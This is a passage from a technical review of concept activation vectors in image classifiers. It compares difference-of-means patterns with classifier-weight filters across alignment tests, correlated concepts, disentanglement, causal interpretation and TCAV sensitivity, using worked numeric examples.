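In VGG16, pattern-CAVs had significantly higher alignment than SVM weights in all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. The SVM weights separated the images better. Pahde and colleagues found the same trends in six other convolutional networks, and when they used lasso, ridge or logistic regression for the filters.

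The classifiers worked despite the poor alignment of their filters. Most filter-CAVs were more than 90% accurate on new FunnyBirds images, and Pahde and colleagues had tuned the classifiers' settings on separate validation images.

They also tried centring the features, dividing each feature by its maximum, and doing both. Rescaling brought the filters closer to the reference directions, but the pattern-CAVs were still closer. Rescaling has no effect on a pattern-CAV converted back to the original units, because the conversion exactly reverses the change. It does change a filter fitted with a penalty on its weights.

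A further analysis of VGG16, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0 compared the error in each entry of a CAV with the variance of the corresponding feature. The filters had larger errors for features with more variance, but the patterns did not. This agrees with the inverse relation between weights and feature scale.

For the timestamp in VGG16, Pahde and colleagues also reduced the number of examples and introduced false labels. The pattern-CAV remained more accurate than the filters with fewer examples. As they labelled more images without a timestamp as having one, the quality of the pattern-CAV stayed high, while that of the filters fell quickly.

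Suppose a fraction f of the images in the concept group do not show the concept but are otherwise typical of the images without it. The difference of means then shrinks from Δ to (1 − f)Δ without changing direction, which explains why the pattern is so robust to false labels. With unlimited data, the weights of LDA would also keep their direction, so the filters presumably get worse because the classifiers fit individual mislabelled images. An SVM is especially sensitive to such images because its weights depend only on examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

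To see what the entries of the CAVs stand for, Pahde and colleagues selected the neurons with the largest absolute entries in each CAV, found the images in which these neurons contributed most to the network's output, and cropped them to the relevant region. For the timestamp, the crops for the pattern-CAV showed timestamps, while those for the filter-CAV included unrelated parts of images. The largest entries also made up a greater share of the total in the pattern-CAV than in the filter-CAV.

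These pictures help explain what a filter contains, but they are weak evidence that the filter is wrong. A neuron that responds to hair or skin texture may have a large weight because it cancels the effect of hair or skin texture on the neurons that detect the timestamp. Which entries are largest also depends on the scale of the features, and high-variance features tend to rank higher in a pattern than in a filter.

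The same experiments include CRAFT, a method that does not use concept labels. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation to find a set of directions, approximating a layer's activations as sums of components with no negative entries. The best of these directions was closer to the timestamp's reference directions than the SVM weights were, but not as close as the pattern-CAV. Identifying the best direction required the reference directions, so in practice someone would have to inspect all of CRAFT's directions and decide which one represents the timestamp.

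### How far the reference favours patterns

Pahde and colleagues measure the alignment of a CAV v of length 1 as the average of v·uᵢ, where uᵢ is the difference between the two activations of pair i, scaled to length 1. This average equals v·m, where m is the average of the vectors uᵢ, so the CAV with the highest possible alignment points in the direction of m.

If all the differences have the same length, m has the direction of the average difference, which is exactly the difference of means in a dataset made up of these pairs. A filter could then at best equal the difference of means on this measure. If the differences vary in length, the best direction can differ somewhat from the difference of means, because every pair counts equally in m regardless of length.

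Pattern-CAVs have an advantage because the concept direction is defined as the change in the activations when the concept is added. A filter that points in another direction is a poor estimate of that change, even if it has other merits. The high alignment of pattern-CAVs is therefore not independent evidence that the network stores the concept along a difference of means.

The experiments test how closely a difference of means between different images matches the changes within pairs. The controlled datasets make this comparison relatively easy. If timestamps are inserted into randomly chosen melanoma images, these differ from other melanoma images only in the timestamp and by chance. In the original ISIC data, band-aids occur only on benign lesions, so comparing band-aid images with all others would also pick up differences between diagnoses.

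A low alignment may mean that the concept has no single direction in that layer, rather than that the estimate is poor. No CAV can have an alignment greater than the length of m, which is below 1 unless all the differences point the same way. For example, if half of the differences were (3, 0) and half were (0, 3), the best CAV would lie halfway between them and have an alignment of only 0.71.

Cosine similarity also depends on how each feature is scaled. Suppose the reference direction is (1, 1) and two estimates of it are (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1). Both have a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the reference. Multiplying the first feature by 10 changes the reference to (10, 1) and the estimates to (10, 0.2) and (2, 1), whose cosine similarities with the reference are now 0.997 and 0.93. Multiplying the second feature instead would reverse the ranking. In a real layer, the features with the largest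 scale dominate the comparison.

Whitening the within-group variation would remove the difference in alignment between the LDA filter and the pattern-CAV. The network's own coordinates are still the natural choice when the analyst intends to add the CAV to activations or compare it with gradients, as in TCAV and model correction, where Pahde and colleagues also report mostly better results with patterns.

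### Concept bottleneck models

Pahde and colleagues recommend filters for telling whether an image shows a concept, for example in the post-hoc concept bottleneck model. They argue that the model's final linear classifier, which takes the concept scores as input, can work even when the CAVs diverge from the concept directions, but needs a precise boundary between images with and without each concept.

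The mathematics supports this, with a qualification. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the CAVs, and let u₁, u₂ and so on be the weights that the final classifier gives to their scores. Its output, apart from a constant, is

u₁(h₁·a) + u₂(h₂·a) + … = (u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + …)·a

The complete model is therefore a linear classifier on the activations, but its weight vector must be a combination of the CAVs. The final classifier cannot use any information that the scores leave out.

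In the example of the two overlapping clouds, the pattern was (1, 0) and the best filter was (1, 2). A single-concept bottleneck with the pattern as its CAV can use only the first feature, and it misclassifies 6.9% of the examples. With the filter as its CAV, it misclassifies 1.0%.

The disadvantage of patterns can disappear when the bottleneck contains more concepts. Suppose it also includes brightness, with the pattern (−2, 1). The final classifier can then rebuild the best filter from the two patterns:

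5 × (1, 0) + 2 × (−2, 1) = (1, 2)

It now makes only 1.0% errors. The brightness score only removes noise from the band-aid score, but someone who sees its positive weight might conclude that bright photographs count as evidence for a band-aid. The suppressor is now a named concept instead of a feature of the layer, so a user is more likely to take its weight at face value.

When CAVs are filters, each score corrects for noise, so an individual score is a more reliable sign that its concept is present. The score may still depend on features that the concept does not change.

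### Other ways to estimate the direction

Walker also looks for an alternative to classifier weights, but uses only activations at the boundary between two concepts. His algorithm selects pairs of activations, one from each concept, that mark this boundary. It scales the difference within each pair to length 1, then fits a vector, which he calls a concept boundary vector, to be as similar as possible to all these differences. The two activations in a pair come from different inputs, so their difference may include more than the change from one concept to the other.

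His main tests use a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each digit is a concept, and each vector describes the change from one digit to another in a layer with 64 features. In almost all cases, a small step along the boundary vector raised the network's output for the target digit more than a step along the classifier weights did. It also lowered the output for the original digit more.

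A vector can strongly affect the output without matching how the activations differ between digits. A small step raises an output fastest along that output's gradient, but a step in that direction may produce activations unlike those of any real digit.

Another of Walker's tests adds the vector for the change from one digit to a second to the vector for the change from the second to a third. The sum should resemble the vector for the direct change from the first digit to the third. Boundary vectors passed this test more often than classifier weights. But differences of means always pass, because if m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the mean activations of the three digits, then

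(m₂ − m₁) + (m₃ − m₂) = m₃ − m₁

This holds for any three groups of activations, even meaningless ones, so the test provides little evidence about whether a vector captures a concept. Walker compares boundary vectors only with classifier weights, so it is unclear whether they offer any advantage over the simpler difference of means.

Some problems with CAVs remain with any estimator. One is spatial dependency, which Nicolson and colleagues list among the properties of CAVs that can make explanations misleading. If the activations have separate features for each image position and all the band-aids in the examples are on the left, the difference of means will mostly represent a band-aid on the left.

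Another problem is that concepts often occur together. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, beards and neckties both appear mainly in pictures of men. The difference in mean activation between pictures with and without neckties will therefore include part of the effect of beards. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) report that such concepts often have similar CAVs, which makes it hard to interpret either concept by itself.

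## Correlated concepts, causation and other limits of patterns

When two concepts often occur together, as beards and neckties do in CelebA, the filter can be closer to the concept direction than the pattern is. This is because a necktie classifier can be more accurate if it subtracts the effect of beards.

### Two concepts in one layer

Suppose that a layer with two features responds to two concepts:

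a = p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + ε

The vectors p₁ and p₂ are the concept directions. Each label is +1 in half of the images and −1 in the rest, so its variance is 1, and ρ is the correlation between the two labels. The noise ε is independent of the labels and has a variance of 0.1 in each feature. The pattern-CAV for the first concept is then

Cov(a, t₁) = p₁ + ρp₂

The least-squares filter is this vector multiplied by the inverse of Σₓ. In every row of the table, p₁ is (1, 0). The cosine similarities compare each vector with p₁, and only the direction of the filter matters.

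| p₂ | ρ | Pattern | Cosine | Filter | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.6 | (1, 0.6) | 0.86 | (0.74, 0.06) | above 0.99 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.46, −0.48) | 0.69 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 | (1.48, 0.36) | 0.97 | (0.38, −0.27) | 0.81 |

In the first row, the two labels agree in 80% of the images, and the pattern is 31 degrees from p₁. Each concept has its own feature, so the first feature alone is almost the best predictor of the first concept. The filter still gives the second feature a small weight, because the first is noisy and a correlated concept provides some extra evidence. With a noise variance of σ², the filter points along (1 − ρ² + σ², ρσ²), which turns towards the pattern as the noise grows. At σ² = 1, the filter is 20 degrees from p₁.

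In the second row, the labels are uncorrelated, so the pattern is exact. The second concept now also raises the first feature, and the filter subtracts the second feature to cancel this effect, which turns the filter 46 degrees away from p₁. The third row combines the two conditions, and both the pattern and the filter are wrong.

Correlation between the labels distorts the pattern, and an analyst can measure this correlation if both labels are available. The filter is distorted by overlap between the concept directions, which depends on p₁ and p₂, the vectors the analyst is trying to find.

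### Regressing the activations on all labels

If both labels are known, a single regression can separate the concepts:

a ≈ h₁t₁ + h₂t₂ + c

Least squares leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with both labels. Taking the covariance of each side with t₁ and then with t₂ gives

Cov(a, t₁) = h₁ + ρh₂

Cov(a, t₂) = ρh₁ + h₂

Subtracting ρ times the second equation from the first leaves (1 − ρ²)h₁, so

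h₁ = (Cov(a, t₁) − ρCov(a, t₂)) / (1 − ρ²)

For the first row of the table, this is ((1, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0.6, 1)) / 0.64 = (1, 0), and the same steps give h₂ = (0, 1). The regression also recovers p₁ and p₂ in the other rows, because the covariances in those rows satisfy the same two equations. With any number of concepts, the directions are the columns of Cov(a, t)Σₜ⁻¹, where t lists all the labels and Σₜ is their covariance matrix.

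The general formula for several filters, ΣₓWΣₛ⁻¹, contains a similar correction, but it uses the covariance of the classifiers' scores, which are noisy estimates of the labels. In the first row it gives (1.16, −0.09) for the first concept, about 5 degrees from p₁. Using the labels directly is better when they are available.

Separating the concepts makes the estimate of h₁ less precise. With n images, the error in each entry of h₁ has a variance of about σ²/(n(1 − ρ²)). A correlation of 0.6 multiplies this variance by 1.6, and a correlation of 0.95 multiplies it by 10. No regression can separate two concepts that always occur together.

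### Balanced sets and matched pairs

An analyst can also remove the correlation by choosing which images to use. Among 200 images with ρ = 0.6, 80 would show both concepts, 80 neither, and 20 each concept alone. Keeping 20 of each kind makes the labels uncorrelated, and the ordinary difference of means then points along p₁. But this discards 120 images, so the error in each entry has a variance of σ²/80, compared with σ²/128 when the joint regression uses all 200.

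The regression assumes that the concepts' effects add up, so a necktie changes the activations equally with and without a beard. The analyst can test this by calculating the difference of means for "necktie" separately for faces with and without a beard. If the two differences point in different directions, a single vector for "necktie" is only an average of them.

For a concept that accompanies one class, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the simpler rule of taking all examples from that class. Otherwise the pattern-CAV mixes the unwanted concept with features that legitimately identify the class. In the skin example, this means comparing band-aid images only with images of other harmless lesions. This removes the difference in diagnosis but not other differences, such as those between clinics.

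These remedies require a label for every concept that might interfere. Suppose nobody has labelled beards. We can still split the beard label into two parts, t₂ = 0.6t₁ + r, where r is uncorrelated with the necktie label t₁. The model in the first row then becomes

a = (1, 0.6)t₁ + (0, 1)r + ε

A second network, in which neckties themselves change both features and r is a separate influence, would produce exactly the same activations and necktie labels. The concept direction would be (1, 0) in the original network and (1, 0.6) in the second, but no calculation that uses only a and t₁ can distinguish the two networks. In the second network, the pattern matches the concept direction exactly and the filter is 26 degrees off, so the filter's success in the first row is not a general reason to prefer filters.

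Matched pairs can settle the question without further labels. If someone adds a necktie to a picture and changes nothing else, the activation moves by (2, 0) in the first network and by (2, 1.2) in the second. It is hard to change nothing else, however. A pasted object can have unnatural edges or lack a shadow, and the difference in activations then includes the network's response to those flaws. An image generator produces smoother edits but may also add unintended concepts.

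### Making correlated CAVs perpendicular

In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) added a pattern-CAV for "necktie" to the internal code of a diffusion autoencoder, a network that turns an image into a code and rebuilds the image from it. The faces gained neckties, but also moustaches and eyeglasses.

To separate such concepts, they adjust the CAVs of all concepts together so as to minimise

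L = L_CAV + αL_orth

The first term is the usual squared error of a pattern-CAV. For CAVs of length 1, the second term is the sum of the squared cosine similarities between all pairs of different CAVs, with each pair counted twice. It is zero when all the CAVs are perpendicular to each other. The factor α sets the strength of this penalty, and another factor, β, can increase it for chosen pairs.

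Erogullari and colleagues tested the method on the last convolutional layers of VGG16 and ResNet18. They used the 40 labelled attributes of CelebA and a version of FunnyBirds in which 70% of the birds with a given beak had a particular tail. After 300 passes through the data, the CAVs were perpendicular or nearly so. In most experiments the average AUC rose, then declined and settled at a slightly lower level.

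In VGG16, the penalty improved the AUC most for "pale skin" and reduced it most for "young". Of the α values tested, from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, those between 10⁻⁴ and 1 gave perpendicular CAVs with a somewhat higher average AUC than no penalty. Larger values caused a sharp drop.

With the perpendicular CAV, the autoencoder added neckties with less effect on other concepts. To test removing a concept, Erogullari and colleagues printed a timestamp on 40% of the CelebA images with blond hair but only 0.5% of the others. They also placed a white box in half of the images with a timestamp and in 10% of those without. A network trained on these images learned to use the timestamp as a sign of blond hair. Removing the ordinary pattern-CAV from its activations helped slightly on images with a timestamp but greatly reduced accuracy on clean ones. When they removed the perpendicular CAV instead, the network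 performed well on both.

The method works best if the true concept directions are perpendicular. In the first row of the earlier table, the pattern-CAVs are (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). Turning them apart by equal angles until they are perpendicular gives exactly the true directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the second row, the pattern-CAVs (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are already correct, but the same procedure turns each 27 degrees away from its concept direction.

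The AUC does not reveal this error because it measures how well a CAV detects its concept. Erogullari and colleagues nevertheless use it as a proxy for whether the CAV has the right direction. If the noise is Gaussian, turning the first CAV in the second row away from its concept direction raises its AUC from 0.95 to 0.99, because the new vector cancels part of the other concept. A rising AUC can therefore mean that the direction got better or worse. Erogullari and colleagues compared their vectors only with CAVs computed one at a time. Regressing the activations on all 40 labels would also have been an informative comparison, since it makes no assumption about the angles between concepts.

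Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest subtracting from a CAV its component along an unwanted vector (Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation). This can overshoot if the unwanted vector is itself a mixture. For example, removing the component of (1, 0.6) along (0.6, 1) leaves (0.47, −0.28), which is 31 degrees from p₁ on the other side. They also doubt that a penalty on cosine similarity is practical in large layers. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of features, so a few CAVs can become perpendicular in many ways. An analyst would probably have to train many CAVs together to narrow down the solution.

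### Statistical dependence and causes

Haufe and colleagues accept that a pattern also highlights features of correlated processes, but argue that it can still be interpreted because those features do depend statistically on the signal. In the first row of the table, the second feature averages 0.6 when the first concept is present and −0.6 when it is absent, so an entry of 0.6 describes the data correctly. The filter in the second row, by contrast, has a weight of −0.48 on a feature that is unrelated to the first concept. Haufe and colleagues add that correlated signals may reflect how the brain works or merely how the experiment was designed, and that data analysis cannot distinguish the two in practice.

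The reply is convincing if the goal is to learn which features vary with the label in a particular dataset, but adding a necktie without also adding a beard requires knowing what the necktie causes.

Weichwald and colleagues worked out which causal conclusions each kind of model supports. Encoding models predict the features from the experimental condition, as patterns do, and a feature is relevant for encoding if it depends statistically on the condition. Decoding models predict the condition from the features, as filters do, and a feature is relevant for decoding if it still depends on the condition once all other features are known. The conclusions also depend on the order of events. In a stimulus experiment, the researcher sets the condition at random before measuring the brain. In a response experiment, the condition is something the person does afterwards, such as moving a hand.

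| Relevant for encoding | Relevant for decoding | Condition is a stimulus | Condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Effect of the stimulus | Inconclusive |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect of the stimulus | Not a direct cause of the response |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | Neither an effect nor context | Neither a cause nor context |

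When the researcher randomises the stimulus, brain activity cannot influence it and no third factor can influence both, so any brain feature that statistically depends on the stimulus must be one of its effects. A feature that depends on a response, however, may not be one of its causes. For example, if one brain process causes both a movement and activity elsewhere in the brain, that activity will statistically depend on the movement without causing it.

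A decoding model alone is inconclusive in both kinds of experiment. Like classifier weights, it can miss a feature whose information is also present in other features, and it can include a suppressor, which only provides context.

Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to recordings from 18 men who were told to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Rhythms in higher brain areas, including the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex, were relevant for encoding but not for decoding. They concluded that these rhythms responded to the instruction only through other brain processes. This left rhythms over the motor areas, the visual areas or both as the direct effects of the instruction.

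The rules assume that no two influences cancel exactly. An earlier table of misleading weights contained such a cancellation, in which the concept raised the second feature by 1 but the feature's weight was zero. The rules would classify this feature as an indirect effect, even if the concept changed it directly.

### Why a pattern does not show that a network uses a concept

For a neural network, a concept in the input corresponds to the stimulus. If someone pastes band-aids into randomly chosen photographs, a pattern entry that differs from zero by more than chance would produce shows that band-aids affect that feature. Such an entry does not show this for ordinary photographs, because the diagnosis or the clinic may influence both the label and the feature.

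The network computes its prediction from the activations, so the prediction is the response, and relating the activations to it identifies only possible causes. A pattern calculated from concept labels does not involve the prediction. Even an exact pattern describes only how the concept changes the activations, and those changes may not affect the prediction.

Suppose the network in the first row of the table computes its output from the first feature alone. The second concept changes only the second feature, so the network does not use it. But its pattern-CAV is (0.6, 1), and moving the activation by this vector raises the output by 0.6, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the concept matters. *ICON decomposition* describes the same problem for any score computed for one concept at a time. A concept the model never used can appear important because it is correlated with one the model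 did use. Joint regression gives the second concept the direction (0, 1), and moving along it leaves the output unchanged.

A classifier's accuracy does not show that the network uses the concept. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that a decoder could tell a particular picture of a cat from a particular picture of a dog using activity in the retina, just because the two images differ. They say that a pattern of activity "represents" something only when it serves to pass that information on to later regions. Testing whether a network's later layers use a concept requires a measurement that includes those layers.

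### Concepts without a single direction

A pattern can also be zero even when the concept strongly affects the layer. Weichwald and colleagues note that zero correlation generally implies independence only if all variables are jointly Gaussian. A label of +1 or −1 is not Gaussian, so a zero in the pattern means only that the feature has the same mean with and without the concept.

For example, suppose a feature measures an object's tilt as −2 for left, 0 for upright and +2 for right. If left and right tilts are equally common, the feature's mean is 0 for both tilted and upright objects. The difference of means is then 0 and the AUC is 0.5, but the variance is 4 for tilted objects and 0 for upright ones.

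Squaring the feature solves this problem, because the square is 4 for every tilted object. Haufe and colleagues allow non-linear functions of existing features as data, so an analyst can add the squares to the data and calculate the pattern as before. The result detects tilt but gives no direction for adding it, since moving the original feature either way tilts the object.

When activations form several clusters, the clusters can also cancel out in the pattern. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) considers the concept "stripes" in a network that recognises tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activations lie around (1, 1) for zebras, (−1, −1) for tigers, (1, −1) for lions and (−1, 1) for cows. A straight line can separate any two species, but no line separates the striped animals from the others. Both groups have a mean of (0,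 0), so the pattern is zero.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the vector with a region. They measure the closeness of two activations with a function k that falls as the distance between them grows. The concept density at an activation is its average closeness to the concept examples minus its average closeness to the other examples. A support vector machine based on k then sets the region's boundary, which can be curved and can enclose several clusters.

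They tested these regions on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of birds, using 200 examples with each concept and 200 without it. The regions recognised concepts in new examples much more accurately than linear classifiers did, especially in later layers. In a separate study of prostate cancer, however, a straight boundary was enough to recognise each of five tumour grades with 90% to 100% accuracy.

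The TCAR score relates a concept to a class by measuring the share of the class's examples that fall inside the concept's region. Its correlation with the true share of examples showing the concept was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. This comparison favours TCAR because TCAR estimates that share directly, while TCAV measures how sensitive the network's prediction is to the concept. A class can show a concept in every image without the network relying on it.

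Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, deal with concepts that follow a curve, so that the direction changes from one activation to the next. They train a non-linear function g that estimates the concept from the activation. With f as the network's output, and ∇f and ∇g as the directions in which f and g rise fastest, the concept gradient is

(∇g·∇f) / (∇g·∇g)

With a single feature, this is the slope of f divided by the slope of g, which is exactly how fast the output changes with the concept. With more than one feature, infinitely many small changes to the activation raise g by the same amount, and Bai and colleagues choose the shortest.

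In a test where each concept was the sine of an input, the mean squared error in the estimated importance of the concepts was 0.0036 for concept gradients and between 0.035 and 0.066 for CAVs from three layers. A second test used photographs of birds with 112 labelled attributes and measured the share of the attributes present in an image that were among the 30 with the highest scores. This share was 98% for concept gradients in three networks and 61% to 73% for TCAV. Like the test of TCAR, this test treats the presence of an attribute as evidence that the network uses it.

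Calculating the gradients of all attributes jointly reduced the share found to 31%. A joint calculation estimates the effect of changing one concept while holding the others fixed. In an example from Bai and colleagues, the output is x₀ + x₁ and the concepts are x₀ and x₀ + 0.1x₁. Raising the first concept by 1 without changing the second requires x₁ to fall by 10, so the output falls by 9 and the first concept receives a negative score. The separate and joint scores are both valid because they describe different changes to the activation.

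Allowing g to be non-linear does not solve the problem with filters. If g is linear, ∇g is the filter w, and the shortest change that raises the score by 1 is w/(w·w). For the two overlapping clouds, this change is the pseudoinverse's vector, (0.2, 0.4), whereas the pattern is (1, 0). If the network's output equaled the second feature, the concept gradient would be 0.4, even though the concept has no effect on that output.

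## Measuring a network's sensitivity to a concept

Kim and colleagues designed TCAV to measure whether a network's prediction depends on a concept. TCAV combines a CAV with the gradient of a class score, so it takes the later layers into account.

### The TCAV procedure

To test whether band-aids influence the class "melanocytic nevus", an analyst follows these steps:

1. Compute a CAV v for "band-aid" at one layer and scale it to length 1.
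2. Run a photograph from the class through the network and record its activation a at that layer.
3. Calculate the gradient g of the class score at a. The class score is the logit, the network's output for the class before the conversion to a probability. Each entry of g gives the rate at which the logit rises with one feature.
4. Take the dot product g·v. This is the network's sensitivity to the concept for that photograph.
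5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every photograph of the class. The TCAV score is the share of photographs with a positive sensitivity.
6. Repeat everything with CAVs trained against other sets of random images, and test whether the mean score differs from 0.5.

If f is the part of the network after the chosen layer, the sensitivity is a directional derivative:

g·v = the limit of (f(a + εv) − f(a)) / ε as ε approaches 0

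The score uses only the sign of this number, so a concept that raises the logit slightly in every photograph scores 1, the same as a concept that dominates the prediction. Kim and colleagues mention that one could also use the number's size.

Step 6 is necessary because any two sets of images produce a CAV, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues typically train 500 CAVs and use a two-sided t-test to check whether their mean score differs from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues use 30 CAVs per concept and compare their scores with those of CAVs trained on pairs of random sets. Their baseline is the mean score of these random CAVs, which is usually close to 0.5.

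In practice, only the random images change between runs, while the concept images stay the same. For a difference of means, each entry then has a variance of σ²/N across runs, where N is the number of random images. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) measured this variance in networks such as CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions. The variance fell roughly as 1/N, and differences of means followed this rule most closely.

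The t-test can detect an unstable CAV but not a CAV that points in the same wrong direction every time. Suppressors cause this kind of stable error in filters. With 500 runs, a significant result can also reflect a very small deviation. For example, a mean score of 0.54 differs significantly from 0.5 if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3.

### Why the vector must be a displacement

The sensitivity measures how the class score changes when the activation moves along v. It therefore measures the effect of band-aids only if v is the direction in which a band-aid moves the activation.

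In the invented two-feature layer, pasting in a band-aid moved every activation by (3, 0). Suppose the logit for "melanocytic nevus" is linear with gradient (0.5, 0.8). Adding a band-aid then raises the logit by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which equals the dot product of the gradient with the difference of means. The dot product of the gradient with the SVM weights, (1, −1), is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so an analyst who used those weights would conclude that a band-aid makes the network less likely to choose this class.

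Filters give the right sign when the network uses the same filter to detect the concept. If the gradient is g = cw with c > 0, then g·w = c(w·w) and g·p = c(w·p) = c, so both are positive. But networks combine features for their own task, so their gradients need not resemble a concept classifier's weights.

### A concept that the model ignores

If a linear model's class score is x₁ − x₂, its gradient is (1, −1) for every input. A concept that raises both features by 1 leaves the score unchanged, so the model's true sensitivity to the concept is zero.

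Let the noise in the two features be independent, with variances of 1 and 4. The LDA filter divides each entry of the concept direction by the noise variance of its feature, which gives (1, 0.25). The sensitivity is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for every input, and the TCAV score is 1. If the variances are 4 and 1 instead, the filter is (0.25, 1), the sensitivity is −0.75, and the score is 0. The model and the concept's effect are the same in both cases. The pattern is also the same, (1, 1), and the sensitivity along it is 0.

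Changing the units of a feature can have the same effect on the filter. When activations change from x to Bx, a pattern becomes Bp and a filter B⁻ᵀw, as shown earlier. The gradient changes in the same way as a filter, so the two products become

(B⁻ᵀg)·(Bp) = g·p

(B⁻ᵀg)·(B⁻ᵀw) = g·(B⁻¹B⁻ᵀw)

The first product never changes, but the second generally does unless B only rotates or reflects the activations. The table gives an example using the model with noise variances of 1 and 4.

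| Second feature | Gradient | Pattern | Filter | Gradient · pattern | Gradient · filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.25) | 0 | +0.75 |
| Divided by 2 | (1, −2) | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Divided by 4 | (1, −4) | (1, 0.25) | (1, 1) | 0 | −3 |

In a network with rectifiers, dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 4 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 4 rescales its activation without changing any prediction. Two networks that always make the same predictions can therefore receive filter-based TCAV scores of 1 and 0 for the same concept.

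### What a score of 0.5 means

Pahde and colleagues treat a sensitivity of zero as equivalent to a TCAV score of 0.5. This cannot hold for a linear model and a single CAV, because all inputs share one gradient and therefore one sensitivity, so the score is either 0 or 1. If the sensitivity is exactly zero, no input has a positive value and the score is 0, the same as if the concept lowered the class score for every input.

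In practice, an estimated pattern will differ slightly from (1, 1), so its sensitivity will be a small positive or negative number. The score is then 1 or 0 by chance, and only its average over many CAVs can be close to 0.5.

Even this average is unreliable if all the runs use the same concept images, because the sampling error from those images is the same each time. Suppose each run calculates a difference of means from equally many concept images and random images, and the errors are Gaussian. For the concept that the linear model ignores, the average score over many runs is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A t-test with 500 runs would give a significant result for this concept about nine times out of ten. Drawing new concept images for each run avoids this problem.

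Nicolson and colleagues do not apply TCAV to layers with no non-linear function after them, since a single CAV can only score 0 or 1 there. In earlier layers, the gradient varies between images, so a single CAV can score 0.5. But a concept that strongly raises the class score in half of the images and strongly lowers it in the rest would also score 0.5. Looking at the individual sensitivities would distinguish such a concept from one with no effect.

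### A rotating distractor

Pahde and colleagues tested both kinds of CAV on a linear model with the gradient (1, −1), which separates two classes, A and B. Some class A examples contain a concept with the direction (1, 1), and the model ignores this concept. They added a distractor, rotated it through 180 degrees, and at each angle fitted CAVs to separate class A examples with the concept from those without it.

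The sensitivity measured with the pattern-CAV stayed at zero, while the sensitivity measured with the SVM's weights depended on the distractor's angle. In the earlier table for a rotating distractor, the filter was 40 degrees from the concept direction when the distractor was at 45 degrees. A filter at that angle, scaled to length 1, gives a sensitivity of 0.91 in absolute value here. The maximum is 1.41, for a vector along the gradient. Moving the distractor to 135 degrees reverses the sensitivity's sign, which changes the TCAV score from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

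### Birds with one informative part

For real networks, the true sensitivity is usually unknown. Pahde and colleagues therefore used FunnyBirds, where an accurate network has to use the class-defining part of each bird. The TCAV score for that part should therefore differ from 0.5. They report the absolute difference between the score and 0.5, averaged over the ten classes, which can be at most 0.5.

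In the last convolutional layers of VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern-CAVs reached 0.5, but filter-CAVs did not show the full dependence on the class-defining parts. In ResNet18, every kind of CAV reached 0.5, and ResNeXt50 and ReXNet100 behaved similarly.

Pahde and colleagues computed each CAV 500 times from different random subsets. With few exceptions, the scores of all kinds of CAV differed significantly from 0.5, so the significance test alone gave no reason to prefer patterns to the other methods.

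Multiplying the gradient and the CAV entry by entry gives a map over the image that shows where the differences came from. For pattern-CAVs in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the positive values were concentrated on the beak or wing. The maps for filter-CAVs were noisy, and for wings in VGG16 the negative values elsewhere outweighed the positive values on the wing. The sensitivity is the sum over the whole map, so small errors at many positions can reverse its sign. On a 7 by 7 grid, for example, +3 at one position and −0.1 at each of the other 48 add up to −1.8.

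In ResNet18, the sensitivity was positive at all 49 positions. Pahde and colleagues suggest that noise in irrelevant regions therefore matters less. Another possible explanation is that ResNet18 only averages over positions and applies a linear layer after its final block. If the activations came from the output of that block, the gradient was the same for every image, and any single CAV had to score 0 or 1. Even a random vector's score would then be as far from 0.5 as possible, so this result is weak evidence that filters work well in ResNet18.

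The absolute difference also does not show the direction of the effect. A CAV that wrongly implied that the defining part counts against its own class in every image would have a score of 0 and still get full marks. The filter-CAVs lost marks when their sensitivities had different signs within a class.

### Contradictions between layers

TCAV scores can also mislead for reasons unrelated to the choice between filters and patterns. Nicolson and colleagues studied several of these with Elements, a synthetic dataset of images that contain four coloured, textured shapes. Each class is a combination of properties, such as "striped triangles", so researchers know which concepts matter for it.

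In one network trained on Elements, the concept "cross" appeared to influence a class positively in one layer and negatively in the next. Classifiers recognised shapes with more than 93% accuracy in every layer tested, so poor detection does not explain the contradiction. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, "striped" had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but appeared irrelevant in earlier ones.

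To measure how common such disagreements are, they calculated the share of layers in which the score exceeded the baseline from random CAVs, subtracted 0.5, doubled the difference and took the absolute value. The result is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the effect and 0 if they are evenly split.

| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean agreement | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Evenly split | 5.5% | 2.1% |
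| Agreement of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

Using patterns would remove one possible source of disagreement between layers. Suppose a matrix B turns the activations of one layer into those of the next. If p is the pattern in the earlier layer, the pattern in the later layer is Bp. If g is the gradient in the later layer, the gradient in the earlier layer is Bᵀg. The sensitivities in the two layers are equal because (Bᵀg)·p = g·(Bp). Filters do not generally give equal sensitivities, and Nicolson and colleagues used filters as their CAVs.

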